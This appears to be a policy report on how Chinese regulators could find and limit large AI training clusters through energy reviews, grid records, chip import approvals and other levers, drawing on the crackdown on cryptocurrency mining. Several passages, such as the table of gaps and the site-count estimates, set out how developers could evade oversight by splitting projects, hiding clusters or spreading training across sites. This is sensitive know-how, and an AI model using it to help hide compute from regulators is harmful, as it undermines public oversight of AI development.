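| Site below a threshold | Energy-conservation review | Registration of computing centers | 460 chips, or 170 if it also escapes registration |
| One project filed as several | Provincial review | Shared grid connection, address or owner | About 18,500 chips in four filings |
| AI chips in a hall approved for ordinary servers | The original review file | MIIT's inspection forms; the electricity meter | About 12,000 chips per 18-megawatt hall |
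| Computing inside a factory, university or telecom building | Industry codes in grid and review files | Registration; site visits | Hundreds in a university, 10,000 or more in heavy industry |
| State-secret project | Review files and the online investment platform | Grid meters; satellite images | 50,000 or more |
| False reporting with local help | Everything that local officials compile | Grid readings; central inspectors; insiders who fall out | 50,000 or more |

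### Gaps that the rules leave open

A site that stays below the review threshold is too small for a large training run on Chinese chips, but the same power would run about 350 of Nvidia's GB300s. By Cunningham's estimates, those could in theory repeat the training of Kimi K3 in about two years and that of LongCat-2.0 in about ten months. Two years is too slow to be of much use to a developer, but ten months may not be. For now, the scarcity of GB300s in China does more to prevent such a run than the threshold does.

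Splitting a project can hide much more. If a developer presented a 37-megawatt campus as four projects, each using just under 10,000 tonnes of coal equivalent (tce) a year, city offices would review all four, and the province would have no file on a site with room for about 18,500 Huawei chips. The rules forbid this but don't define when two buildings count as one project. Under Inner Mongolia's rule, when a single project spans two cities, the office responsible for the main building takes the lead and consults the other. Bundled projects go to each city separately, and perhaps nobody adds them up. The grid company is more likely to notice a split campus, because a 37-megawatt site usually needs a shared high-voltage connection.

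Older data halls are a more ordinary problem, since an owner can fill one with AI servers without meaning to hide anything. In its call for new data center proposals, the Shanghai Commission of Economy and Informatization (2022) asked for at least 18 megawatts per project and an average of at least 6 kilowatts per rack. Several halls on the commission's 2023 list of cleared projects are exactly that size. An eight-chip Huawei server draws about 12 kilowatts, as much as two 6-kilowatt racks, so the owner would have to leave half the racks empty or rebuild the power supply and cooling. Spreading the servers out might avoid the new review that rebuilding could trigger.

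Shanghai's tax office could notice the change before energy officials do. Applicants had to promise at least 200,000 yuan in revenue and 10,000 yuan in tax per kilowatt each year, counting the business the data center supports. For an 18-megawatt hall, that comes to 3.6 billion yuan in revenue and 180 million in tax. A district official who checks those promises has good reason to ask who the tenants are.

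The size of a cluster that can be hidden inside another kind of building depends on how much power the building already uses. The largest aluminum smelters draw 1.2 to 1.6 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, so a 20-megawatt cluster would add less than 2 percent. The grid company would bill it under the smelter's account and industry code. A university would have trouble hiding more than a few hundred chips, because its own load is much smaller. Telecom buildings are probably the least worrying of the three, since MIIT regulates the operators directly and they have little reason to refuse its surveys.

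### Secret projects and false reports

State-secret projects do not appear in the review files, whatever their size. A secret cluster of 50,000 chips would still need about 100 megawatts, and the grid company would know where the power went. The missing files matter less to the central government as a whole than to the officials who run the registry, who might be searching for a site that another part of the state built and does not intend to disclose to them.

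False reporting is harder to bound because it can affect several records at once. Local officials approve projects, compile statistics and carry out many of the inspections, and they also want investment. In May 2026 Mao Shengyong, a deputy head of the National Bureau of Statistics, said that unlawful reporting persisted in some regions and fields, according to the bureau's newspaper, 中国信息报 (2026). Under Inner Mongolia's rule, consulting firms that supply false information for an energy review can be fined and lose their illegal earnings, and officials who break the rules during a review can be disciplined or prosecuted. These penalties deter violations only if someone outside the local government checks for them.

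### How officials searched for cryptocurrency miners

In its crackdown on cryptocurrency mining, China tried to find a large number of computers whose owners wanted to hide them. Miners run specialized machines day and night to solve numerical puzzles, and a network such as Bitcoin pays them in new coins. Several provinces began closing mines in the spring of 2021. In September the NDRC and ten other agencies banned new projects nationwide and ordered local governments to phase out the existing ones. Local governments' energy-saving assessments would include their enforcement of the ban on new projects, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021).

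The agencies divided the search for miners by the records each held. Market regulators checked business registrations, power authorities looked for unusual electricity use, telecom regulators checked network traffic and banks watched for suspicious payments, according to Science and Technology Daily's *密织防范网络，淘汰虚拟货币“挖矿”* (2022). Some regions also encouraged citizens to report miners, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Bitcoin dives as China widens crackdown on crypto mining* (2021).

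Large cryptocurrency mines were easy to spot by their power use. Inner Mongolia closed 45 projects in the first nine months of 2021, which would in theory save 6.58 billion kilowatt-hours a year. That is an average of 17 megawatts each, close to the 20 megawatts that a 10,000-chip cluster uses. China Daily's *Sichuan targets virtual currency mining* (2021) reported that Sichuan officials had a list of 26 suspected projects. Chinese media said the power to all the province's mines went off at midnight on a Sunday in June.

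The search through network traffic found much smaller operations. Most miners connect their machines to a mining pool, a service that combines their work and shares out the rewards. Telecom officials in Jiangsu looked for traffic to these pools and found 4,502 internet addresses. The machines behind them used 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 2.4 kilowatts per address, which is about one machine each and too small a load for a grid company to notice. About a fifth of the addresses belonged to public institutions, according to Fortune's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China's state firms* (2021), and neighboring Zhejiang found 184 addresses suspected of mining at public expense.

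Peking University (2021) told its departments in November that higher authorities had reported cryptocurrency mining on some of its computers. The university found that malware, rather than the computers' owners, was responsible in most cases, and ordered every department to check its systems within days. That month, NDRC spokeswoman Meng Wei said the commission would focus on industrial-scale mining and on state-owned bodies (Ouyang, 2021, *More crackdowns aimed at currency mining underway*).

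Two of the gaps in the table also appeared in the search for cryptocurrency miners. BNN Bloomberg's *China warns state firms on crypto mining, mulls punitive steps* (2021) reported that some miners posed as data research or storage companies. To detect mining inside real data centers, Shanghai relied largely on the operators' assurances. In 2022 the city's economy and planning commissions told operators to check their own sites and their customers, then sign a pledge by 25 June. Operators that broke the pledge risked higher electricity prices and a mark on their public credit records.

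Small hydropower stations in Yunnan were selling electricity illegally to Bitcoin miners, and grid meters would not have recorded the sales. Officials estimated that ending the practice would save 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year, an average of 228 megawatts, which is more than twice the load of the 100-megawatt example site. As at Zhongwei's solar farm, the gap between generation and deliveries to the grid would show roughly how much electricity the customers took.

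### The mining company in Fuzhou

With local help, one of the largest known cryptocurrency mines stayed hidden for years. From 2015 to 2021, Xiao Yi was the Communist Party secretary of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province (not the better-known capital of Fujian). During a trip to Germany on the city's behalf, Xiao and the head of a local firm signed a deal with Genesis Mining, a large foreign mining company, to build "supercomputing" data centers in two phases for more than $1.6 billion, according to The Block's *The story behind a massive bitcoin mining heist in China* (2021). The city said the site could hold half a million servers but did not say what they were for.

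In 2018 the central government told local governments to help cryptocurrency mining companies leave the market and banned new mining projects under any name. The Fuzhou company kept running about 160,000 machines and used about 10 percent of the city's electricity from 2017 to 2020, China Daily reported. Xiao had departments invent statistics and reclassify the company's power use. He also pushed agencies to arrange more than 2.4 billion yuan in loans, guarantees and other support.

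The company posed as a big data and cloud computing business, and Xiao told it to put on a performance for inspections, according to Shen (2023), in *Crypto-mining Chinese official given life in prison for scheme involving bribes*. Visiting officials saw what looked like a model of the digital economy. In August 2023 a court in Hangzhou sentenced Xiao to life in prison for abuse of power and for taking more than 125 million yuan ($17.4 million) in bribes (Caixin, *Ex-Provincial Official Gets Life for Bribery and Aiding Crypto Mining*, 2023).

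A dispute between business partners seems to have exposed the mine. In September 2018 the local firm stopped paying Genesis Mining and kept the coins. Genesis Mining sued for the return of 560,000 graphics chips and 60,580 Antminer S9 mining machines. When the case stalled, the company raised it through the German embassy, and China's Supreme Court eventually ordered the return of nearly half a million of the chips. The Block argues that the case drew higher officials' attention to what the "supercomputing" business really did. Its account relies partly on unnamed sources, and the Party didn't explain how the investigation began when it announced Xiao's arrest.

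The mine was probably about as large as the biggest Chinese training sites of 2026. An Antminer S9 draws about 1.3 kilowatts, so 60,580 of them need about 80 megawatts. Even at 100 watts each, the graphics chips would add 56 megawatts. With everything running at once, the load would have been well over 100 megawatts, enough for more than 50,000 Ascend 910Cs.

Nobody could hide the buildings or the electricity use, so Xiao and the company disguised what the machines were doing. Disguising AI computing would be easier, because a data center that used a tenth of a city's power was very unusual in 2018, but by 2026 many local governments were competing to attract one.

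### Mining after the ban

Science and Technology Daily reported that almost all large mines had closed by the end of 2021, but mining as a whole appears to have continued in China. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, estimated China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining at 46 percent in April 2021, zero in July and August, 22 percent in September and 21 percent in January 2022. The United States had the largest share by the end of August 2021, at 35.4 percent.

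Miners could hardly have rebuilt a fifth of the world's mining capacity in a few weeks. Cambridge locates machines by the internet addresses that mining pools record, and its researchers thought it likely that many Chinese miners had stayed in China and used foreign addresses to hide their location. Chinese mining therefore probably never fell to zero, and officials who relied on the same kind of traffic data would have missed those miners too.

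Later figures also show a large industry. The mining company Luxor estimated that China had 14.05 percent of Bitcoin mining in late 2025, third after the United States and Russia, according to TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025). This was a mining speed of about 145 exahashes per second. Coinspeaker's *China’s Underground Bitcoin Mining Rebounds to 14% of Global Hashrate Despite Ban* warns that this estimate also depends on internet addresses, which miners can disguise. Sales of mining machines support the estimate, and a seller's accounts are a useful check because they don't depend on the buyer's honesty or internet connection. China accounted for 2.8 percent of revenue at Canaan, a large maker of these machines, in 2022 and 30.3 percent in 2024.

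Much of the mining had returned to places with spare power. A miner in Xinjiang told Reuters that a lot of the region's energy couldn't be sent elsewhere, according to the text carried by LexisNexis. Blockhead's *China Reclaims Position as Major Bitcoin Mining Hub Despite 2021 Ban* (2025) also mentions a surplus of data centers. A half-empty data center is an obvious place for a miner, since its owner would have reason not to ask many questions.

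Officials inspected Bitcoin mines in Xinjiang in December 2025. Harper's *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang* (2025) cited industry sources who said that about 400,000 machines had gone offline, with a combined mining speed of 100 EH/s and a load of roughly 1.3 gigawatts. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) put the lasting loss nearer 20 EH/s. The drop looked larger because American miners had cut their power use in cold weather at the same time. Some Xinjiang miners may also have switched off for the weekend and come back when the inspectors had left.

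If 100 EH/s takes 1.3 gigawatts, the 145 EH/s of mining in China four years into a nationwide ban would have needed about 1.9 gigawatts, or more with older machines. That is about a tenth of the average load of all China's computing centers in 2025, or as much as 19 of the 100-megawatt sites. In February 2026 the central bank and seven other bodies issued a new notice on virtual currencies. It keeps the instruction to find and close existing mines and to forbid new ones, according to *中国境内虚拟货币监管新规 42 号文的解读与思考* (廖 and 夏, 2026).

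### Where mining and training differ

Training is harder to hide than mining in several ways. Each mining machine works independently and needs only a thin internet connection, so an owner can divide 10,000 of them among a hundred sheds without losing any output. An owner who switches them off for a weekend loses only that weekend's income. In ordinary training, the chips have to exchange updates many times per second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains. According to *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, large-scale training usually depends on very fast links in a known layout, identical chips, and a stable pool of hardware under one operator.

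The equipment and people behind an AI cluster are also easier to trace than those behind a cryptocurrency mine. A cluster of 10,000 AI chips costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and only a few companies make such chips. Anyone who has used a mining machine can probably run a few hundred more, but few engineers know how to keep thousands of AI chips working on one job for weeks. Most of those engineers work for companies that the Chinese government knows well.

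In other respects, cryptocurrency mining is easier to find than AI computing. Mining machines do only one thing, so an inspector who sees a hall full of them knows the owner is breaking the ban. AI chips are legal and often subsidized, so if Beijing limited only the largest training runs, inspectors would have to work out what the chips were doing.

Network traffic would also be much less useful for finding AI clusters. Mining machines connect to pools with known addresses, but a company training a model in its own building needn't contact any outside service, and the heavy traffic between chips never leaves the site. The method that found single mining machines in Jiangsu could therefore miss a cluster of 10,000 chips.

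### Training spread over several sites

Mining's main advantage is that it divides easily, and training may be starting to gain the same advantage. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish distributed training, which links several clusters, from decentralized training, which pools computers from a community of contributors. Distributed training matters more here because a Chinese cloud or telecom company already has sites in many provinces and doesn't need volunteers.

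Developers may have ordinary reasons to divide a training run among several sites. *CrossPipe* (2025), which proposes a way to schedule training across data centers, notes that cloud customers often can't get a large block of chips in one region. Developers may also divide a run because one site can't supply enough power. Epoch AI has sketched a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, although it expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first. The dozen sites would average more than 800 megawatts each, so officials could hardly miss them, but the permit and energy files wouldn't show that they were all training the same model.

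Developers usually divide a training run across sites by having the sites communicate less often. Normally, all the chips combine their updates after every step. In DiLoCo, each site instead trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites combine their changes. This cuts the data sent between sites by a factor of up to 500, with only a small loss in quality when few sites take part. Developers can cut the data further by rounding the numbers to 4 bits or sending only the most important changes.

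Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reviews what developers had done with these methods by the end of 2025. Training INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns), took about 6 × 10²² calculations. Participants trained independently for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent seven minutes exchanging updates. The largest finished runs used up to about 6 × 10²³ calculations, about one-seventeenth as many as LongCat-2.0. Another model, with 72 billion parameters, was being trained on a network that delivered about as much useful computing as 3,750 Ascend 910C chips would at 30 percent efficiency. Those chips would need about 7.5 megawatts if they were all in one place.

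Epoch AI thinks that training frontier-scale models over the internet is technically feasible but unlikely this decade. Decentralized runs have grown about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the largest centralized ones. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about five and a half years. Epoch AI mainly doubts whether small companies and volunteers can gather enough chips, an objection that is weaker for a large Chinese company that already owns them.

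Experiments in 2026 were smaller. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) tested models of 178 million to 1 billion parameters and let groups of weaker participants split a copy of the model among themselves. This required extra compression, which reduced quality modestly. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes a small model that researchers trained across three supercomputers with different hardware. Communication added only 6 percent to the training time when the sites exchanged updates every 1,000 steps. Sites left the run four times, and the system passed their unfinished work to other sites without losing any training data.

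However, that model performed worse than the same model trained in one place. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, was 34.7 rather than 28.2. That 23 percent gap is large for a developer trying to build a leading model, but it comes from one small model and may not apply to larger ones. The researchers see a practical benefit in letting a team combine scattered allocations of computer time into one run.

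Many recent models are harder to train across several sites because they send each piece of text to a few specialized parts of the network, called experts, and the chips that hold the experts have to exchange data constantly. Developers therefore usually train these models in one data center, according to *FoMoE* (2026), which presents a method meant to train them across several sites without making them worse. DeepSeek-V3 is a model of this kind, so progress on such methods would matter a great deal in China.

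Connections between data centers are less of an obstacle than they may seem, because data centers can rent much faster lines than homes use. Epoch AI calculated that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would take 5,000 years over home internet lines if the participants exchanged full updates at every step. At 10 gigabits per second, with updates sent as 4-bit numbers once every 500 steps, all the exchanges would take about three days. Each site would send and receive about 670 gigabytes each time. A telecom company could notice such large, regular transfers, but backups between data centers can look much the same.

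### How many small sites equal one large one?

The 100-megawatt site in the earlier example has about 83 megawatts of IT load, enough for 55,600 Ascend 910Cs. The number of small sites needed to replace it depends on which record they have to stay out of and how much efficiency the developer loses by splitting the training run among them.

Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight is equivalent to having 1.5 times less computing. Continuing that trend to 10,000 sites gives a loss of about sixfold. If the loss grows at the same rate in between, the number of sites needed for a run of the same length is approximately:

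sites = (83 ÷ IT load of each site in megawatts)^1.24

An exponent of 1 would mean no loss. The table uses an assumed PUE of 1.34 for the small sites where the threshold depends on total energy use.

| Each site stays just below | IT load per site | Sites with no loss | Sites with the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration, at 100 standard racks | 0.25 MW | 330 | 1,360 |
| Energy-conservation review, at 1,000 tce | 0.69 MW | 120 | 380 |
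| Shanghai's energy reports, at 800 standard racks | 2 MW | 42 | 100 |
| Provincial review, at 10,000 tce | 6.9 MW | 12 | 22 |

Avoiding every review would be very expensive, because the 380 sites would hold about 176,000 chips, more than three times as many as the single large site, and draw about 350 megawatts. They would outnumber all the data centers in Jiangsu. Each would also be large enough for registration, so the developer would have to leave 380 entries out of the list or spread them over many companies. To escape registration too, the developer would need more sites than the NDA's platform monitored nationwide at the end of 2025.

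A developer with fewer chips and more time could use 120 sites, which by the same estimate would lengthen a seven-week run to about four months. Each site would have enough memory for a model like DeepSeek-V3. Training it takes roughly 11 terabytes for the weights, gradients and optimizer state, and the 460 chips at each site have about 59 terabytes.

These counts are uncertain because nobody has measured the loss with hundreds of sites and a very large model. Better chips would reduce them. With GB300s, about 55 sites below the review threshold would match the Huawei site's computing speed, before accounting for any loss.

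*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares dividing a run in this way to splitting bank deposits to stay below a reporting limit. It warns that large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade if the methods keep improving. Mueller, a critic it cites, argues that governing AI computing would require total control of distributed computing, which he considers unrealistic at best. Based on the figures for China, the problem seems likely to be less severe in the next few years. Hundreds of tiny sites are poorly suited to training a large model, but a dozen or two medium-sized ones might be practical, and a cloud company may already have them.

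Each of those medium sites would have a city-level review file, a grid account and a registration entry, and most would look like ordinary data centers. An official could add up the sites that belong to one company, but the known records have no field for a job that runs in several places. Xiamen's reporting format comes closest to showing such a job because it includes hourly figures for each customer. If a dozen cities collected the same data and somebody compared them, one customer using thousands of chips in every city for the same seven weeks would stand out.

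## Turning the records into a limit on training clusters

An official who spotted one customer training a model across a dozen cities would still need the authority to stop the job. Chinese agencies can refuse permission for a data center, charge it more for electricity or disconnect it, but they acquired those powers to save energy and keep the grid stable. How well the powers would work on AI depends on whether Beijing limited new sites or existing ones, and whether it limited electricity or the training itself.

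New sites are easier to limit than existing ones, because the developer still needs several approvals and may not have bought the chips yet. By MIIT's figures, China added almost 60 percent of its September 2026 AI computing capacity within the previous year, so a freeze on construction would soon have an effect. But existing clusters would keep running, developers who already had an approval would have up to two years to start building, and owners could put new chips into existing data halls.

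A limit on power is easier to enforce than a limit on training, but it may not reduce training. Suppose the 100-megawatt site in the earlier example uses 40 megawatts for training and 60 for inference, and the grid company cuts its supply to 70. The operator can take the whole cut from inference and continue training at full speed. If the site only trained models, halving its power would stretch a seven-week run to about 14 weeks, or somewhat less, since chips tend to work more efficiently at lower power. A limit on training would not affect other services, but officials would have to know which jobs the chips were running.

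### What the existing powers allow

| Lever | Legal basis | Speed | Past use | Use against training under current rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing or suspending energy reviews | Energy Conservation Law; NDRC Order No. 31 | Days, for new sites only | Parts of nine provinces in 2021 | Only on energy grounds |
| Holding a site to its approved energy use | Order No. 31 and provincial rules | A year or more | Energy inspections | Limits energy only |
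| Higher electricity prices | NDRC and local pricing policy | Weeks or months | Heavy industry since 2004; Beijing data centers since 2021 | Raises costs only |
| Disconnection | Electricity Law; approved rationing plans | Hours or days | Much of the country in 2021 | Only in a shortage or after a violation |
| Conditions on public funding | The terms of the funding | Weeks | Guidance against foreign chips in 2025 | Possible at funded sites |

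In August 2021 the NDRC told local governments to suspend energy reviews of energy-intensive projects for the rest of the year in the parts of nine provinces and regions where energy use per unit of output had risen. The order exempted major projects in national plans. A similar order today would probably spare the largest AI sites, because the 2024 plan for greener data centers promises computing centers in the national AI program a secure power supply and a faster review.

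The same plan contains a less drastic way to limit growth. It encourages provinces to approve a new data center's energy use only if older, inefficient ones close and free up at least as much. A province that applied this strictly could hold the total power of its data centers constant, but their computing capacity would still grow because the new chips would do more with each megawatt.

Enforcing a site's approved energy limit would be too slow to stop a particular training run. The limit applies to a yearly total, so a seven-week run would be over long before anyone compared the total with the approval. Most sites also use far enough below their approved amount of energy to fit in a large run without exceeding it.

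Higher electricity prices would do little to discourage a developer with a valuable model to train. Under Beijing's 2021 rules, data centers with a PUE above 1.4 pay a surcharge of 0.2 yuan per kilowatt-hour, or 0.5 yuan if their PUE is above 1.8. For the cluster of 10,000 Huawei chips, the lower rate would cost about 35 million yuan ($5 million) a year and the higher rate 88 million, both small compared with the price of the servers. By the estimate that Irene and Nick quote, electricity is 5 percent of a large site's three-year cost, so doubling its price would add only 5 percent. The 2024 plan's proposed surcharges also depend on efficiency, so an efficient training site would pay nothing extra.

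Cutting off electricity is the fastest way to enforce a limit, but the legal grounds for it are narrow. The Electricity Law requires grid companies to supply customers continuously when the system is working normally. They must give notice of any interruption, and the permitted grounds are maintenance, lawful rationing and a customer's illegal use of electricity, which do not cover training a large model. Cutting off a whole building would also disconnect any bank or hospital that rents space there, so officials would do better to order the operator to pause particular jobs.

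The NDRC could probably add questions about AI chips to the energy report by amending its own order. Beijing would need a new State Council regulation to stop a training run at a privately funded site and punish a refusal, but it would not need a law from the national legislature. A notice from MIIT or the NDRC would not be enough. Under the Administrative Penalty Law, where no law or State Council regulation exists, a ministry's rule can impose only warnings, public criticism and limited fines. A State Council regulation could also let officials order a business to stop operating.

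### The power rationing of 2021

Provinces cut industrial power quickly in 2021 for two reasons. Coal was scarce and expensive while the state kept electricity prices low, so many power stations lost money on every kilowatt-hour they generated. Several provinces were also about to miss their energy targets, and in August the NDRC had publicly given nine of them its most serious warning.

Yunnan responded within a month. On 11 September, provincial officials ordered producers of yellow phosphorus and industrial silicon to keep their average monthly output 90 percent below August levels for the rest of the year. Some factories in Guangdong could run only two days a week. By the end of September, about 20 provincial-level regions had restricted power in some form.

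The speed caused serious harm. In the northeast, where the shortage threatened the stability of the grid, operators cut power to homes and traffic lights with little or no warning. At a foundry in Liaoning, 23 workers went to hospital with gas poisoning after a power cut stopped the ventilation. Goldman Sachs estimated that the shortages affected 44 percent of China's industrial activity, and lowered its forecast for the year's economic growth from 8.2 to 7.8 percent. In October the central government changed course, pushing mines to produce more coal and letting most coal power sell for up to 20 percent above the benchmark price, with no ceiling for energy-intensive users.

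Cutting off a few dozen AI sites would be a much smaller operation, and the largest have their own high-voltage connections. But a 90 percent cut like Yunnan's would not end training, because the 100-megawatt site would still have 10 megawatts, enough to run about 5,000 Huawei chips. Silicon output is also easier to measure than AI training, because silicon can be weighed. And Yunnan's restrictions lasted only months before Beijing relaxed them because of their cost, while a limit on training might have to last for years.

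### Conditions on chips

Beijing has already tried to control which chips go into data centers, mostly through unpublished instructions. The clearest public example is a modest requirement in the 2024 plan that new and expanded data centers use servers that meet the energy-saving level of a national standard, GB 43630-2023, or better. This gives officials a basis for asking about the hardware as well as the building, although the plan doesn't mention AI chips.

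In March 2025 the Financial Times reported that the NDRC had gone further, citing documents that advised companies to use energy-efficient chips in new and expanded data centers. Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with US export rules, reportedly failed the requirements, and Nvidia's executives sought a meeting with the head of the NDRC, according to Quartz. Harici's *Beijing’s energy rules threaten Nvidia H20 chip sales in China* describes the requirements as advice that would keep the H20 out only if officials enforced it strictly. Both articles rely on the Financial Times report, so neither independently confirms it. The guidance evidently wasn't enough, because Chinese authorities sent companies further notices that summer discouraging them from using the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump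 Pivot* (2025).

Domestic-chip quotas are less well documented. Shanghai's guidelines set a target for more than 50 percent of the computing and storage chips in the city's AI computing centers to be domestic by 2025. PC Gamer's *China has reportedly told its data center operators to source more than 50 percent of their chips from domestic manufacturers* cites an industry adviser who told the South China Morning Post that the target had become mandatory nationwide. That account comes from one unnamed person, and later projects suggest that many developers either hadn't heard of the rule or didn't follow it.

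The November 2025 guidance was tougher because it applied to projects already under construction. Two people told Reuters that new data centers with any state funding could use only domestic AI chips, according to The Jakarta Post's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (2025). Sites less than 30 percent complete had to remove their foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide case by case on projects further along. At least one private company with state funding had to suspend a project in the northwest that would have used Nvidia chips.

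The guidance could apply very widely. Reuters counted more than $100 billion in state funding for AI data centers since 2021 and found that most Chinese data centers had received some. However, its sources didn't name the agency behind the order or know whether it applied nationwide. Global Trade Alert, a database of trade measures, lists the guidance as still in force, but that listing is based on the same press report.

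Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia also rewarded large data centers that used domestic chips by cutting their industrial power prices by up to half, the Financial Times reported in November 2025. The discounts came after companies faced higher power bills from the less efficient Chinese chips, according to Semafor's *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Chinese provinces offer steep power discounts to AI companies using China-made chips* puts the reduced price at about 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour. If that is half the normal price, the 10,000-chip cluster would save about 70 million yuan ($10 million) a year. But Dai's guide to the hubs lists ordinary prices in the west as 0.28 to 0.40 yuan, so the saving may be smaller.

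To grant such a discount, somebody has to check which chips a site uses. The provinces that gave it should therefore hold chip declarations for some large data centers, linked to the customer's grid account. Those records would be valuable to a registry, but they would cover only companies that wanted the discount. The discounts may also conflict with the 2024 plan, which calls for an end to local price breaks for energy-intensive industries, though it is unclear whether data centers count as an energy-intensive industry.

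A year after the ban on foreign chips in state-funded sites, developers were still planning to use them. AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 150 procurement notices, contracts and other documents and found Chinese projects worth over $3 billion designed around Nvidia's restricted H100, H200 and H800 chips. Some belonged to universities or to ventures with local government backing. The total includes buildings, power systems and plans that may never be carried out, and the review doesn't establish that any project broke the guidance. But developers were willing to name restricted chips in their paperwork, which they probably wouldn't have done if they expected local officials to stop them.

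### What changed in 2026

In 2026 the central government began deciding whether to allow large purchases of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip that Washington now lets some Chinese companies buy. Early reports conflict about the terms. In January officials told companies to buy the chip only when "necessary", without defining the word, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases*. Later that month, MLex's *China greenlights initial Nvidia H200 orders under 70:30 purchase ratio* (2026) reported approvals for several hundred thousand chips, on condition that buyers also bought a fixed proportion of domestic chips. TRT World wrote that Beijing had only discussed such a quota.

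Few of those chips arrived at first. By August the NDRC was deciding on server orders case by case, and ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules*. Business Standard (2026) reported that Washington had cleared Chinese groups to buy up to 100,000 each, but Beijing wanted them to keep most of the chips outside the mainland. In November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese import approval, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

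Import approval is a better way to limit new training clusters than any of the energy rules. The NDRC learns the buyer, the type of chip and the number before the chips reach a building, and it can refuse the import without cutting anyone's power. A batch of 10,000 H200s is also worth tracking, since it is almost five times as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3. Some chips still enter through intermediaries, but by the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, so the unofficial supply was far too small to meet demand.

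One reported condition covers how the chips may be used. In July The Information wrote that China's largest AI companies could buy a limited number of H200s for training only and should use Chinese chips for inference. Trivium China's *Beijing rations Nvidia H200 chips to its top AI firms* (2026) adds that the chips may process only public data, not sensitive information about customers. This is the closest precedent for a rule on use, but neither account explains how officials would check compliance. A limit on training would also reverse Beijing's current policy, which saves its best imported chips for training.

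A similar control on domestic chips would have to start with the manufacturers. Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market fell from 55 percent in 2025, by one research firm's estimate, to 34 percent of shipments in the first half of 2026, by another's. Chinese chips are in short supply. *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, is working at 98 percent of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the newest chips. If Beijing told Huawei to deliver large orders only to registered sites, buyers would have few alternatives.

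State ownership of new sites may grow too. Bloomberg reported in June that the NDRC was leading work on a draft plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of AI data centers. State telecom companies would run most of them, and local suppliers would provide at least 80 percent of the core technology, according to *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026). Beijing could then limit training at those sites by instructing the operators, which is simpler than regulating private landlords and their tenants.

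A Chinese company that ran into a limit at home might try to train abroad. Kok and colleagues cite an estimate that overseas data centers provided about 30 percent of Chinese companies' AI computing. US rules that took effect on 19 November 2026 require a license to provide Chinese customers with large amounts of computing power outside the United States. If the rules hold, they will make a Chinese limit harder to avoid, although the US government introduced them for a different purpose.

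### What provincial leaders gain and lose

Provincial officials have good reasons to want large AI sites and few to report what the sites do. Data centers bring investment, construction and sometimes a lot of tax, as Shanghai's requirements for new projects show, and local governments with half-empty centers have reason to welcome almost any tenant. Officials will rarely have to refuse a site for lack of power. Fortune (2026) reported that Goldman Sachs expects China to have about 400 gigawatts of spare generating capacity by 2030, roughly three times what all the world's data centers will need.

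Carbon targets are the main pressure in the other direction. In April 2026 the central offices of the Communist Party and the State Council issued *碳达峰碳中和综合评价考核办法* (2026), rules for a yearly assessment of every province's Party committee and government. The assessment has five control indicators: total carbon emissions, the reduction in emissions intensity, coal use, oil use and the share of energy from non-fossil sources. Supporting indicators cover areas such as energy saving, industry and transport. A province fails if it misses one control indicator or three supporting ones.

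The Party uses the result as an important reference when deciding on leaders' promotions. A province that fails has 30 working days to send the central leadership a plan to correct its problems. The NDRC can also order spot checks or hire outside firms to verify the figures.

These rules give provinces a reason to track coal use and carbon emissions, but not chips. A data center that runs on new wind and solar power may barely hurt a province's score, even if it is training the largest model in the country. A province that relies on coal might prefer to reject a large site, but it would treat a training cluster the same as a web host that draws as much power. Wu quotes an analyst who expects more detailed targets for individual sectors. These might cover data centers, but they would probably still be set in terms of energy.

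The penalty for false data also may not deter a province from shielding an AI site. A province fails automatically if falsified or concealed data seriously distort its result. But the 100-megawatt site uses only about 0.3 percent of an average province's electricity, so concealing all of that use would barely change the province's score. Local officials could also report the electricity accurately and still misstate what the chips were doing.

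### Would central pressure be enough?

One reason to expect provinces to comply is that Beijing appoints their leaders, approves imports of the best chips and owns the two largest grid companies. In 2021 provinces severely cut power to their own industries to meet central targets, and they also closed most large cryptocurrency mines. A limit on training would involve far fewer sites than either campaign. Most of the companies able to train a leading model are also well known and depend on Beijing for licenses, chips and public contracts, so central officials could summon their executives without going through a province.

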